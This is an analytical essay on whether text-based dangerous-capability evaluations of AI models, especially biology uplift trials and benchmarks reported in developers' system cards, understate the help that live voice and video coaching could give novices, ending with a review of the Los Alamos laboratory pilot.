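# Do AI safety tests miss the risk from live video and voice coaching?

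## What uplift is, and why live coaching might change it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could materially help someone cause serious harm. AI developers and governments run these evaluations, especially for biology. Most use text. Testers either grade a model's written answers to written questions, or give volunteers a chatbot and count how many finish a task.

Live coaching is spoken or on-screen guidance during a task from an AI that receives live sound, video or both. For example, a phone or a pair of glasses can stream video of someone's hands to a model, which talks them through the job. A test that scores typed answers may miss how much such a system can help someone who has good instructions but limited manual skill. If it does, a developer could release a model based on a reassuring result that is a poor measure of the help people would actually get.

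Testers have known about this gap for a while. When OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory planned a study of AI help in the laboratory by voice and camera, Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024) noted that OpenAI's earlier experiments had covered only written tasks and text. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran more than 20,000 evaluations of AI help with fraud across 14 language models, all of them text-based, and warned that AI-generated images, audio and video might give different levels of uplift. Generated media differ from live coaching, but the limitation is similar.

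### How testers measure uplift

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, call the term a misnomer because some uplift studies find no improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting usages, so two organisations can both report "low uplift" and mean different things. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI, UK AISI ties the term to bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next.

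Suppose dealers in antique watches worry that AI could help untrained people make convincing fakes. They first write a threat model, which states who might cause harm, with what skills and resources, and by what route. Theirs describes one person with no training, ordinary tools and a few free weekends, who would sell the fakes through an online shop. To avoid training forgers, the testers choose a proxy task, a harmless task that needs similar skills. Volunteers must take apart a cheap mechanical watch and put it back together so that it runs.

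The testers recruit 200 people who have never opened a watch and split them at random. Half get the internet and an AI chatbot. The other half, the control arm, get the internet alone. By Sunday evening 30 of the 100 people with AI have a running watch, against 20 of the 100 without. The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it:

(30/100) ÷ (20/100) = 1.5

A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The ratio doesn't show how many people succeed without the AI. Three successes against two also give 1.5, but the AI has then produced one extra watch per hundred people instead of ten. The result also depends partly on chance. With 100 people in each arm, the usual 95% range around that 1.5 runs from about 0.9 to 2.5, so the result is consistent with a chatbot that slightly lowers success as well as one that more than doubles it. With 1,000 people in each arm and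 the same percentages, the range would shrink to roughly 1.3 to 1.8.

Whether a figure of 1.5 should alarm the dealers depends on the threat model, because a watch that runs is still far from a convincing fake. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue that the threat model should determine what to measure. For one imagined actor, they say, it may be enough to ask whether the person finished, while for another the amount or quality of the product matters. They also distinguish knowledge-based uplift, such as writing a better plan, from what they call real uplift, which is doing the task competently with one's own hands.

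McCaslin and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, that search engines now build AI into their results, so an "internet only" control group gets some AI help anyway. Participants may also use a chatbot at home or swap tips with the other group. This tends to pull the risk ratio towards 1 and make the AI look less useful than it is.

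In terms of the watch trial, typed tests understate the risk if well over 30 of those 100 people would have ended up with a running watch with a live coach watching by camera. The number could also be below 30 if the coach hindered them.

### Four kinds of help

The simplest kind of AI help is a written answer to a written question. It is also the easiest to test, because a grader can score the answer without recruiting volunteers or timing them. The user can reread the answer as often as necessary, but has to know what to ask and then work out how to carry out the written instructions by hand.

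In a typed chat that accepts photos, the volunteer can also send a picture of the half-built watch and ask what is wrong with it. Here, "typed help" means help from a chatbot through written messages, with or without still images uploaded by the user. A photo saves a lot of description, but the user has to suspect a problem, put down the tweezers, take the picture and wait for a reply. A still image also shows little about how someone is moving.

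Live voice lets the volunteer ask a question without using their hands, for example while holding a spring in place, which may be the only moment when the question matters. Without a camera, they still have to describe the scene, and beginners often don't know the names of the parts. Spoken instructions are also hard to skim or go back over.

Live video lets users show the coach what they are doing. In a 2024 statement about GPT-4o, reproduced by R&D World, OpenAI said that someone unfamiliar with a laboratory could show the set-up to the camera instead of describing it in writing. Video also lets the coach correct a movement while the user is making it and give warnings the user never asked for, which no typed exchange allows. Such warnings matter most for beginners, who often do not know that they have made a mistake.

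Consumer products now do some of this. Google's Guided Vision, a feature for blind and low-vision users, describes what a phone camera is pointing at and gives spoken directions, such as to pan right or step back (Keverenge, *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*, 2026). In November 2026 Google began taking pre-orders for camera glasses with hands-free help from its Gemini models (Izadi, *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair*, 2026). In December it began rolling out Gemini 4 Live, a model for spoken conversation, in its Gemini app and Search (McNeal, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live*, 2026). With the user's permission, the model can watch through the camera and speak up when the picture changes, though this is so far available to developers in preview. Google puts the delay from request to first sound at 0.39 seconds, down from more than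 a second in the previous version, according to a Chinese technology-news report (凤凰网科技, *谷歌发布两款Gemini 4语音模型，实时翻译起播缩短至不到2秒*, 2026).

That figure measures how soon the model starts talking. Choosing the right moment to talk is harder, and the measured results are poor. *FLUID* (Zhao, Peng et al., 2026) streamed recordings of people being guided through practical tasks, such as making coffee, by a human instructor who watched their view remotely. Five AI systems received the recordings, including Gemini 3.8 Live, the immediate predecessor of Google's newest live model. For each moment when the person needed help but hadn't asked for it, the study scored from 0 to 1 whether the system said the right thing in time. Gemini 3.8 Live averaged 0.063 on one set of recordings and 0.020 on the other, compared with 0.921 and 0.881 for the human instructors.

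The human scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers built the answer key from those same instructors' remarks. A system could get no credit for sensible advice that differed from theirs, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of this size. When the researchers told Gemini when to speak, its score on the first set rose to 0.259, and when they also supplied the relevant facts about what the person was doing, it rose to 0.354. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in timing and in reading the scene, but plenty remained even with help on both.

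Making a system speak more often also makes it more distracting. Zhao and colleagues also built a coach and compared it with a stripped-down version in which a language model decided whether to say something. The stripped-down version caught more of the moments when the user needed help, but it made nearly 15 unprompted remarks a minute, against 1.3 for the full version, and talked during three quarters of the time that the user was speaking. Interruptions that frequent would probably make it very hard to do delicate work such as reassembling a watch.

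AI coaches can also confidently misread what they see. *GuideMe* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a coach's job as a loop of instructing, observing and correcting. It tested vision-language models (AI models that take images or video together with text and answer in text) on videos of cooking, fitness, household tasks and handling objects. In one video, a person making a pizza in a mug needed a warning about the measuring spoon, but one model congratulated them on the herbs and moved on to the cheese. Across the tests, Gemini 3 Pro scored 33 out of 100 when the person needed the next instruction and only 20 when they had made an error.

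This model, the best balanced in Liu and colleagues' test, appears to have missed about a third of the interventions it should have made. They report 22%, but in their table that appears to be a share of all the moments tested, including those when silence was correct. In the main test, the researchers also gave the models a correct history of the conversation at every step, so earlier mistakes did not carry over. The models missed more when they had to rely on their own earlier remarks.

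Neither study measured uplift. Both scored the feedback AI systems gave on recordings of people who could not hear it, so neither shows whether a beginner does better with a flawed coach than with a good web page. A coach that misses most errors might still help if it catches the few that would have ruined the job.

### How much does hands-on skill matter?

The case for worrying about live coaching rests on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is hard to write down, such as hand technique or judging by eye whether a step has worked. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak describe three kinds in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, an October 2026 essay from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that somebody could write down, or already has, but that usually goes unsaid or is hard to find. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like muscle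 memory. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group whose members each hold part of it. In watchmaking, an unwritten rule about which part to refit first would be weak tacit knowledge, the right pressure on the tweezers would be somatic, and a workshop's routines would be communal.

Jia and colleagues think that people who study biological risk rely too heavily on this idea. In their view, the term groups together skills that take enormously different amounts of time to learn, which makes several small barriers and a few large ones look like a single large barrier. They estimate the learning times as follows.

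| Skill | Time to acquire |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

They argue that expert judgement is a real barrier but basic bench skill is not, and that the least demanding routes to misuse need only basic skill. As evidence, they cite the roughly 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that US institutions awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter an international competition in biological engineering each year. These numbers show that the skills can be taught, but they are weaker evidence about a person working alone, since nearly all of those students had teachers and a working laboratory. However,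 the essay also cites amateurs who work in community laboratories and at home.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, takes the opposite view in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She argues that step-by-step AI instructions are only explicit knowledge, the part that can be put into words. Some skill is unconscious, so experts cannot describe it, and others learn it only by working beside them for a long time. Other knowledge belongs to teams or whole organisations and disappears when they break up. Beginners also cannot tell when the AI is wrong. Her main historical case is a Soviet facility that received extensive protocols and samples for a weapon from the institute that had designed it. Production took five years, and the gaps in the facility's knowledge closed only after a team from the institute came to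 work there.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is discussing the whole course of a weapons programme, including scale-up, organisation and the many specialists involved, while Jia and colleagues are discussing a person learning laboratory procedures. A reader could accept the Soviet case and still think that a determined beginner could learn basic bench technique in a couple of months. The two sides do disagree about whether that beginner would then be dangerous.

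Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI takes a position somewhere between them. Her essay *Tacit Knowledge* argues that hands-on skill is a real barrier today for someone without a mentor, but that technology could reduce it, for example through real-time video feedback on laboratory work. A reader who reported experience with such materials replied that the essay slightly exaggerated the difficulty, and that ordinary hand-eye coordination was enough for most of the work. Trials with beginners can provide evidence on this disagreement about basic technique. They provide much less evidence about communal knowledge, because few of them keep a team together for years.

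### The argument that typed tests understate the risk

With these pieces in place, the worry about live coaching comes down to five premises.

1. Lack of hands-on skill is a real barrier for people without training.
2. Typed help conveys that skill poorly.
3. Live coaching conveys it better.
4. Current models can coach live.
5. Present tests leave live coaching out.

If all five hold, and hold strongly enough to matter, then typed tests understate what current AI systems can do for a beginner.

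The first and third premises are in tension. If Jia and colleagues are right that a beginner can pick up the basics alone in a few weeks, there is little barrier for a live coach to remove, and the coach may mainly save time, much as a human supervisor turns weeks into days in their table. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, the barrier is high, but the third premise is doubtful, because a live coach still gives advice in words, and on her account beginners lack something other than words. The argument works best between these two cases, for skills that are hard to learn from a page but visible to a camera. Keeping steps in order and recognising a common failure both seem to fit that description, but the feel of a tool in the hand does not, or at least not obviously.

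An eight-week laboratory trial with 153 beginners, run by the research group Active Site, gives the second premise some support. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the group's paper on the trial, suggests that demonstration may convey hand technique and visual judgement better than text does. This helps the argument only to a limited extent, because anyone with internet access can already watch demonstrations, and the control arm usually has that access. A live coach therefore has to improve on a good recorded video as well as on a chatbot. Its advantage over the video is that it can respond to what a particular person is doing.

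The argument therefore depends heavily on the fourth premise, that AI can coach live. Products that watch and talk plainly exist, but the results of Zhao and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues are evidence that AI can't reliably notice a beginner's mistake and correct it in time, at least for the models they tested. The answer may also change faster than the tests do. One of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that people conflate how well users do with an AI today and how well they would do a few years after its release, once they had become much better at using it. A trial mostly measures how well users do today, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how well they would do later.

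The fifth premise is a matter of record, and anyone can check it against what developers and governments have published about their tests.

### The rival worry

Many researchers fear the opposite error, that written tests overstate how much an AI would help. A typical benchmark question comes from an expert, uses the correct technical terms and contains everything needed to answer it. A beginner at a bench may not know which detail matters or what the thing in front of them is called, and may follow a wrong answer. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* makes this criticism of tests that people often treat as predictors of how useful a model will be to beginners. It also reports that in the group's own trial, access to AI models gave no statistically significant advantage on the most demanding measure. On tasks done at a computer, however, Scale Labs and its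 partners found that non-experts with AI consistently beat an internet-only group, and on several benchmarks beat trained experts too.

This is a problem of construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability people care about. The worry about live coaching is too, and both concerns can be valid at once. Suppose the chatbot in the watch trial had answered 90 out of 100 written questions about watch repair correctly. Someone who saw only that score would probably have expected more than ten extra running watches, so the written test would have overstated how much the chatbot helped. Still, 30 volunteers succeeded by typing, and far more might have succeeded with a competent coach watching their hands.

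## Written tests and the safety reports that rely on them

A company that releases a major AI model usually publishes a safety report, often called a system card, with results from its dangerous-capability evaluations. Finding out whether current tests leave out live coaching requires reading what developers publish. The biology questions in these evaluations have become much more practical since early 2024, when OpenAI published one of the first large trials, but people and models still answer them in writing.

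### OpenAI's GPT-4 trial

*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024) reports a trial with 100 people. Half were biologists with PhDs and professional wet-lab experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group the internet alone and the other half the internet plus GPT-4. Everyone wrote answers to five research tasks in sessions of up to five hours. Together, the tasks covered the stages of making a biological weapon. The experts with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

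Graders marked the answers out of 10 without knowing which had involved AI. With GPT-4, the average accuracy score was 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 points higher for students. The average completeness score was 0.82 points higher for experts and 0.41 points higher for students. None of these differences was statistically significant, and people with GPT-4 worked no faster. OpenAI concluded that the model gave "at most a mild uplift".

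The evidence for that conclusion was weak. OpenAI acknowledged that the trial, with about 25 people in each arm of each group, could detect only very large effects. GPT-4 also had no web browsing or other tools, which may have limited its performance. On the other hand, OpenAI suspected that some of the gain in completeness came from chatbots tending to write long answers, which contain more details for a grader to credit.

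The completeness score is the most relevant to live coaching, because OpenAI meant it to show whether an answer included the tacit information needed for key steps. A written answer can include an expert's rule of thumb, but it cannot capture manual skill. OpenAI acknowledged that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat, and that the trial did not test whether anyone could physically make one.

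### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and its research partners introduced the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. Its questions cover practical laboratory problems, and several developers report scores on it. Anthropic has described the test as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", an industry body (quoted on TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* page).

PhD-level virologists, some of them still doctoral candidates, wrote the 322 questions and reviewed one another's work. In Chow's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, Seth Donoughe of SecureBio says that a question usually describes what someone has been growing, in what conditions and for how long, explains what has gone wrong, and asks for the most likely cause. The researchers wanted questions that a web search would not answer, including some about knowledge that experienced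 colleagues normally pass on in person.

Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the person or model has to pick out every true one. A single mistake means no credit. Suppose someone judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. On a question with five statements, they will get full credit about a third of the time:

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

With ten statements, the figure falls to about 11%. This strict marking helps explain why the 36 expert virologists who took the test averaged only 22.1%, even on questions in their own fields.

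OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% in 2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) notes that this put it above 94% of the virologists. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already beaten them all too. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for the next OpenAI model, and Anthropic reported 57.4% for its Claude Mythos Preview. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reported 55.8% and SecureBio 57.8%. SecureBio's figure excludes the questions the model refused to answer.

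Some of the questions include a still image. Testers sometimes leave these questions out, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers only the text-only part of the test. Even the full version differs greatly from live video. The image is a single frame, and the question's author already knew what the problem was. The accompanying text gives the history of the experiment, and the list of statements shows the model what to consider. A live coach receives video in which little may be wrong for long stretches, and it has to notice for itself when something is. Models did badly at this in tests by Zhao and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, and researchers have also begun to test them on video of laboratory work.

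The score may therefore overstate what a camera-based coach would catch, because the test writer has already identified the problem in the question. It may also understate how much such a coach would help, because a beginner with a camera does not have to write a good question first.

News coverage has tended to skip over this. The title of Chow's article describes AI outsmarting experts "in the lab", though neither the models nor the virologists did any lab work for the test. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Chow that many more people with much less training would be able to handle viruses. He may be right, but Active Site's bench trial suggests that picking out true statements about an experiment is different from carrying one out.

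There is still a good case for the test. If Jia and colleagues are right about learning times, a written troubleshooting test measures help with diagnosing failures, the slowest skill to learn, while a camera mostly adds help with manual technique, which is quick to learn. Their essay came from SecureBio, which also makes the test. One weakness in this defence is that troubleshooting begins with noticing that something has gone wrong, and test-takers are already told this in the written question.

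### Beginners with chatbots, at a desk

A model's test score does not show how much the model would help a beginner. Zhang and colleagues, who work mainly at SecureBio and Scale AI, tried to measure this with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Their study appears to be the source of the Scale Labs result mentioned earlier.

Ten of the participants came from fields such as English, philosophy and political science. Over two months they answered written questions from six sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had backgrounds in science or engineering and could program. Each typically did one longer computing task from two further sets, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. People with AI could use several leading models from mid-2025 and compare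 their answers. People without AI used ordinary web search and had to avoid Google's AI summaries.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the controls, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers for each wrong one, so it is not the same as the risk ratio in the watch example. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a risk ratio of roughly 3.5. That is still a large gain, although the novices with AI got more than four out of five answers wrong.

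On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without. The virologists had averaged about 22%, so people with no scientific training who used AI did better than specialists at written virology troubleshooting. Across the whole study, novices with AI outscored those without it on seven of the eight sets, and outscored experts on three of the four sets with expert scores.

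The exception was a long virology design task. The controls averaged 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone had received the key paper on the subject, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that the task tested understanding a paper instead of finding one. A beginner at a bench with good instructions is in a somewhat similar position, and typed help might add little there too. One task is weak evidence for that, especially since the participants' instructions were missing a required section and the models sometimes refused to help.

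### What the novices left unused

The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25.3% and a model alone scored 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the scores were 42.2% and 60.5%. These figures somewhat exaggerate the gap because they compare the best model with the average novice, who may have used a weaker one. On a test about human pathogens, for which Zhang and colleagues give an average for the models, novices with AI and models alone both scored about 41%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, novices with AI scored 27.8%, higher than even the best model alone, which scored 21.1%.

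Still, the pattern shows a problem of elicitation, which means getting the best help a model can give. The novices had the same expert-written questions as the models and could presumably have pasted them in word for word. So where they did worse than the models, much of the gap probably came from how they used the answers. More than 80% of the participants with AI tried to check what the models told them, and about half were unsure what to do when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. Overruling a correct answer lowers a beginner's score, but a beginner has little way of knowing which answers are correct.

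Beginners at a bench don't start with a well-written question, so typed help would lose even more of its value there. A live coach that can see the work might recover some of that value, but a camera would not help these novices decide what to believe. Spoken advice during a task might make their judgments worse, because they would have less time to check it, or better, because they would have less time to overrule a model that is right. The participants worked on digital tasks, so the study cannot show which would happen. Zhang and colleagues say that how their results carry over to the wet lab is an urgent and open question.

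To help people use the models well, OpenAI trained its 2024 participants in how to get good answers from GPT-4, and Zhang and colleagues gave theirs many hours and a choice of models. Neither trial could measure the gains that come with years of use.

### Voice and video in OpenAI's reports

OpenAI built GPT-4o for spoken conversation, but its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports no biological test of voice. OpenAI concluded that the model's voice feature "doesn't meaningfully increase Preparedness risks", its name for the severe risks it tracks, which included biological threats. It based this conclusion on evaluations of the model's text capabilities, and reported testing audio as well only for persuasion. For biology, it used a text-based test designed much like the GPT-4 trial. Experts and novices answered questions relevant to making a biological threat, with help from the internet, from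 GPT-4o, or from a version of GPT-4o that did not refuse.

OpenAI did have people test live voice and video before release. In the last of four phases of red teaming, in which outside testers looked for problems, 65 people held real-time voice and video conversations with near-final versions of the model through a phone app. Over the four phases, testers covered subjects including scientific capabilities. Such exploration can turn up a worrying example, but it can't measure uplift without a control group.

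OpenAI also used computer-generated speech to turn existing written tests into spoken ones, and then scored the words of the model's replies. On its safety tests, 99% of replies to text and 100% of replies to speech were safe, so the model's training to refuse harmful requests had carried over to voice. The results don't show how useful spoken help would be to someone in the middle of a laboratory task. OpenAI acknowledged that generated speech may miss things like background noise and people talking over one another. It also wrote that further work was needed to show whether the results of its text-based medical tests held for audio.

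Persuasion is the only risk that OpenAI scored for both text and voice. Text just reached "medium" risk and voice was "low", so a richer medium does not necessarily bring more risk. However, the two studies had different designs, and changing someone's political opinion has little in common with correcting their grip on a tool.

Two years later, OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it suspects one of the main obstacles for a novice is learning wet-lab skills, "especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting". This view closely fits the concern about live coaching. OpenAI uses four sets of written questions to test whether the model can help with these skills.

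| Test | Format | Expert reference score | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 questions, choose all true statements, some with a still image | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 short-answer questions on errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | 60 multiple-choice questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
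| TroubleshootingBench | 156 short-answer questions on procedures not available online | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

For three of the tests, the reference score is roughly that of an expert who did better than four out of five colleagues. For the tacit knowledge test, it is the score that the experts' most common answers would earn. OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get a deliberately high estimate of what the model knows. With refusals counted this way, Astra passed three of the four reference scores. OpenAI treats it as "High" capability, the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help towards a known severe threat.

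The biology section lists no test with voice or live video. OpenAI mentions earlier wet-lab uplift studies and says that more of them might change its conclusion, but it does not say whether any used a microphone or a camera. OpenAI also warns that its evaluations are a lower bound on what a model can do, and that "novel interactions" are one of the things that might reveal greater capability. Live coaching could well be such an interaction, though OpenAI does not name it.

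All four tests can be done at a desk, although the obstacle OpenAI has in mind arises during hands-on lab work. TroubleshootingBench comes closest to that work. Scientists wrote down procedures they had used themselves, introduced realistic slips, and described the failed result. The model has to work out what went wrong from this written account. A beginner describing a failed experiment would leave out any slip they hadn't noticed, so a written test could understate the help that a good live coach would give.

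If a report doesn't mention a voice test, someone may still have run one, because companies leave a lot out of their reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compares developers' reports with STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues. For one laboratory test, OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, some of them only partly.

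Astra's written results were alarming enough for OpenAI to apply its safeguards for high-risk biology, and a live test that showed even more help for novices would have left the model in the same category. The initial worry, that a developer might release a model because of a falsely reassuring written test, therefore does not apply to Astra. The gap between written and live tests matters more for a model that follows video well but scores below the reference levels on written tests. It also matters for anyone estimating how large the risk is, rather than whether it crosses a threshold.

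### Anthropic's trials of written protocols

Anthropic has reached a similar judgement about novices. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.1, it rates the model CB-1, meaning that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that the model falls short of CB-2, the level at which it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic wrote that it was much less clear whether the earlier Mythos 5 reached CB-2 than it had been for previous models, and that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups.

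MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that Anthropic already accepts that several of its models can help people with basic training, so it now concentrates on whether they can replace or speed up experts.

Anthropic's trials with people have changed in the same way. In its 2025 trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, novices drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Zhang and colleagues, the uplift was large enough to contribute to stricter safeguards for Opus 4, although they criticise earlier uplift studies in general for having as few as eight to ten participants. Later trials asked people with PhDs in biology to write detailed laboratory protocols. In the Claude Opus 4.5 trial, which Anthropic reported in late 2025, experts with the model did 1.97 times as well as experts with only the internet.

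Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that PhD-level biologists with AI averaged 64% of the available marks, about 1.7 times the 37% average for those with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant. A virology trial in the same card counted critical failures, or mistakes serious enough to make the plan fail. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, compared with 6.6 for people using the older Claude Opus 4.6, and even the best plans were not fully workable.

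It is hard to say what 4.3 critical failures would mean in practice. A written plan fails whether it has one fatal mistake or six. In a laboratory, someone could try the first steps, see that they had not worked, and go back to the model for help. A written trial doesn't allow this, so it may understate what a persistent person could achieve with AI. It may also overstate it, because a perfect protocol earns full marks even if the person who wrote it could never carry it out.

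The lack of a camera probably matters less in these trials than in tests of novices. A biologist with a PhD and laboratory experience already has most of the manual skill that a live coach might supply, and can describe a problem precisely in a typed message. Typed tests seem a reasonable way to assess whether AI can replace a rare specialist's judgement, but they are a poorer way to assess how much a complete beginner gains.

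The only 2026 evidence here about Google comes from an outside test, in which SecureBio found that Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored every virologist. That result and Anthropic's protocol trials cannot show whether either company also tests voice or live video for biological help. OpenAI says nothing about such testing, which is evidence only about OpenAI.

### Why developers rely on written tests

In 2024 OpenAI said it studied access to information because it considered this the most immediate risk, given that the main strength of AI systems at the time was putting together existing written knowledge. That focus was sensible for GPT-4. It is harder to defend as the only approach now that models can process video and speak, and OpenAI has since named hands-on skill as a main obstacle.

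OpenAI said that money, time and the danger of spreading harmful information had limited its 2024 trial to 100 people. It had to vet participants and supervise their sessions, and a laboratory trial would also need equipment, materials and safety rules. Existing written tests are cheaper, and developers can run the same questions on every new model. When OpenAI converted its written tests to speech for GPT-4o, it said this let it reuse its existing datasets and tools.

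Release schedules probably matter as much, though developers say less about them. SecureBio had access to the pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, which is long enough to run hundreds of questions many times. Active Site's trial had beginners work in a laboratory for eight weeks. By the time researchers have analysed a study of that length, the developer may have replaced the model.

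The best argument for written tests is precaution. If a model does well enough on the questions, OpenAI assumes that it could help novices and applies the safeguards, without waiting for proof that novices can succeed at a bench. If that assumption is wrong, the model refuses some legitimate users, which is much better than leaving a model that could help novices without safeguards. But the argument only works for high scores. A model may score poorly on written troubleshooting because it knows too little to help anyone, or because the help it could give depends on seeing what the person is doing.

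## The Los Alamos pilot: planned with voice and camera, run with typed text

The most direct way to find out what written tests miss is to give beginners a live coach in a laboratory and count how many succeed. In July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, announced a study roughly like this, but in the trial that Los Alamos eventually reported, people typed their questions.

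### The plan

OpenAI (2024) said the study would examine how GPT-4o could help people in a physical laboratory through vision and voice, including a then-unreleased real-time voice system. Experts and novices would carry out and troubleshoot standard laboratory tasks, which were safe stand-ins for more complex work that could be misused. The researchers would measure how much GPT-4o improved completion and accuracy. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o had not tested whether voice helps people with biological tasks, and this study would have done so.

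OpenAI gave two reasons for going beyond its earlier GPT-4 trial: people can describe each step of a laboratory technique in writing and still be unable to perform it correctly with real samples, and a model that can see and hear might help people learn faster than one that only writes. Together, these reasons are nearly the full argument that typed tests understate the risk, and they came from a company that was building a live coach.

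Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) published its own announcement on the same day. The lab put more weight on the danger, noting that nobody had yet assessed how much models with vision and voice could make it easier for non-experts to create a biological threat. Yet it then mentioned only experts as participants. This may just be loose drafting, but the trial included only novices.

### What the study became

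A year later, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), a short public update, reported that AI had guided non-experts through an experiment in a real laboratory and that the findings showed ways AI can raise novices' skills. It gave no numbers and did not mention a control arm or a camera.

The update suggested a firmer finding than the data support. In the full paper, released in December 2025, Romero-Severson and colleagues are more careful. They call the study a pilot, say that the results are "consistent with skills-based uplift occurring", and warn that the trial was too small to give statistically significant results.

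The participants were ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a wet lab. The researchers randomly assigned five to the control arm, which could use anything on the internet except AI. The other five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers. They typed their questions at a terminal, and the researchers encouraged them to use "deep research", a mode in which the model searches the web and writes a long report.

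Everyone received the same materials and the same proxy task, which was to get harmless bacteria to produce a harmless protein. The task took three days, and each day's work depended on success the day before. At the end, an instrument checked whether the sample contained the protein. A technician had already confirmed that the task could be done with the materials provided. The researchers kept participants apart so that they couldn't copy one another, and watched them throughout for safety. Anyone who failed could try once more.

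### Why the researchers dropped voice and video

In early design work, the researchers had volunteers use a version of ChatGPT that handled live video, sound and text, because they thought untrained people might respond better to spoken and visual instructions than to written ones. Volunteers generally found the system distracting and ended up relying on the text. Some complained that it interrupted them with questions too often. Others disliked its voice or struggled to position the camera to show their work clearly.

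The model also gave bad advice about equipment. It often confidently told people to press a red button on a device that had none, which the researchers called the "red-button" problem.

This is a surprising mistake for a system with a camera. A text-only chatbot has to guess what a machine's controls look like, but a model receiving video should be able to see them. The paper doesn't establish what went wrong. The camera may have had a poor view, or the model may have relied on what such machines usually look like rather than on the video.

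*Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, treats the error as a warning that AI laboratory assistants can perform much worse than their demonstrations suggest. It argues that a confident mistake at the bench can waste hours and make unsafe improvisation more likely. That fear is reasonable, but the pilot reported confusion, not lost hours or accidents. Advice to press a button that doesn't exist is also one of the easier mistakes to catch, since even a beginner can see that the button is missing. Wrong advice about a real dial would be harder to notice and more likely to ruin the work.

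All this is weak evidence about live coaching in general. The researchers informally observed volunteers using one early system, whose interface they considered less refined than those of public products. The volunteers had received only general instructions for using it. The researchers don't report how many volunteers took part in this stage or how many finished the task, and they had no comparison group doing the same work with typed help.

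The trouble with equipment seemed to go away when the researchers switched to o1, but they also dropped the camera and voice and added deep research at the same time. The earlier model might have invented the same button in a typed chat. The paper also says that "volunteers in the AI group" met errors about equipment, without saying at which stage, so o1 may have made such errors too.

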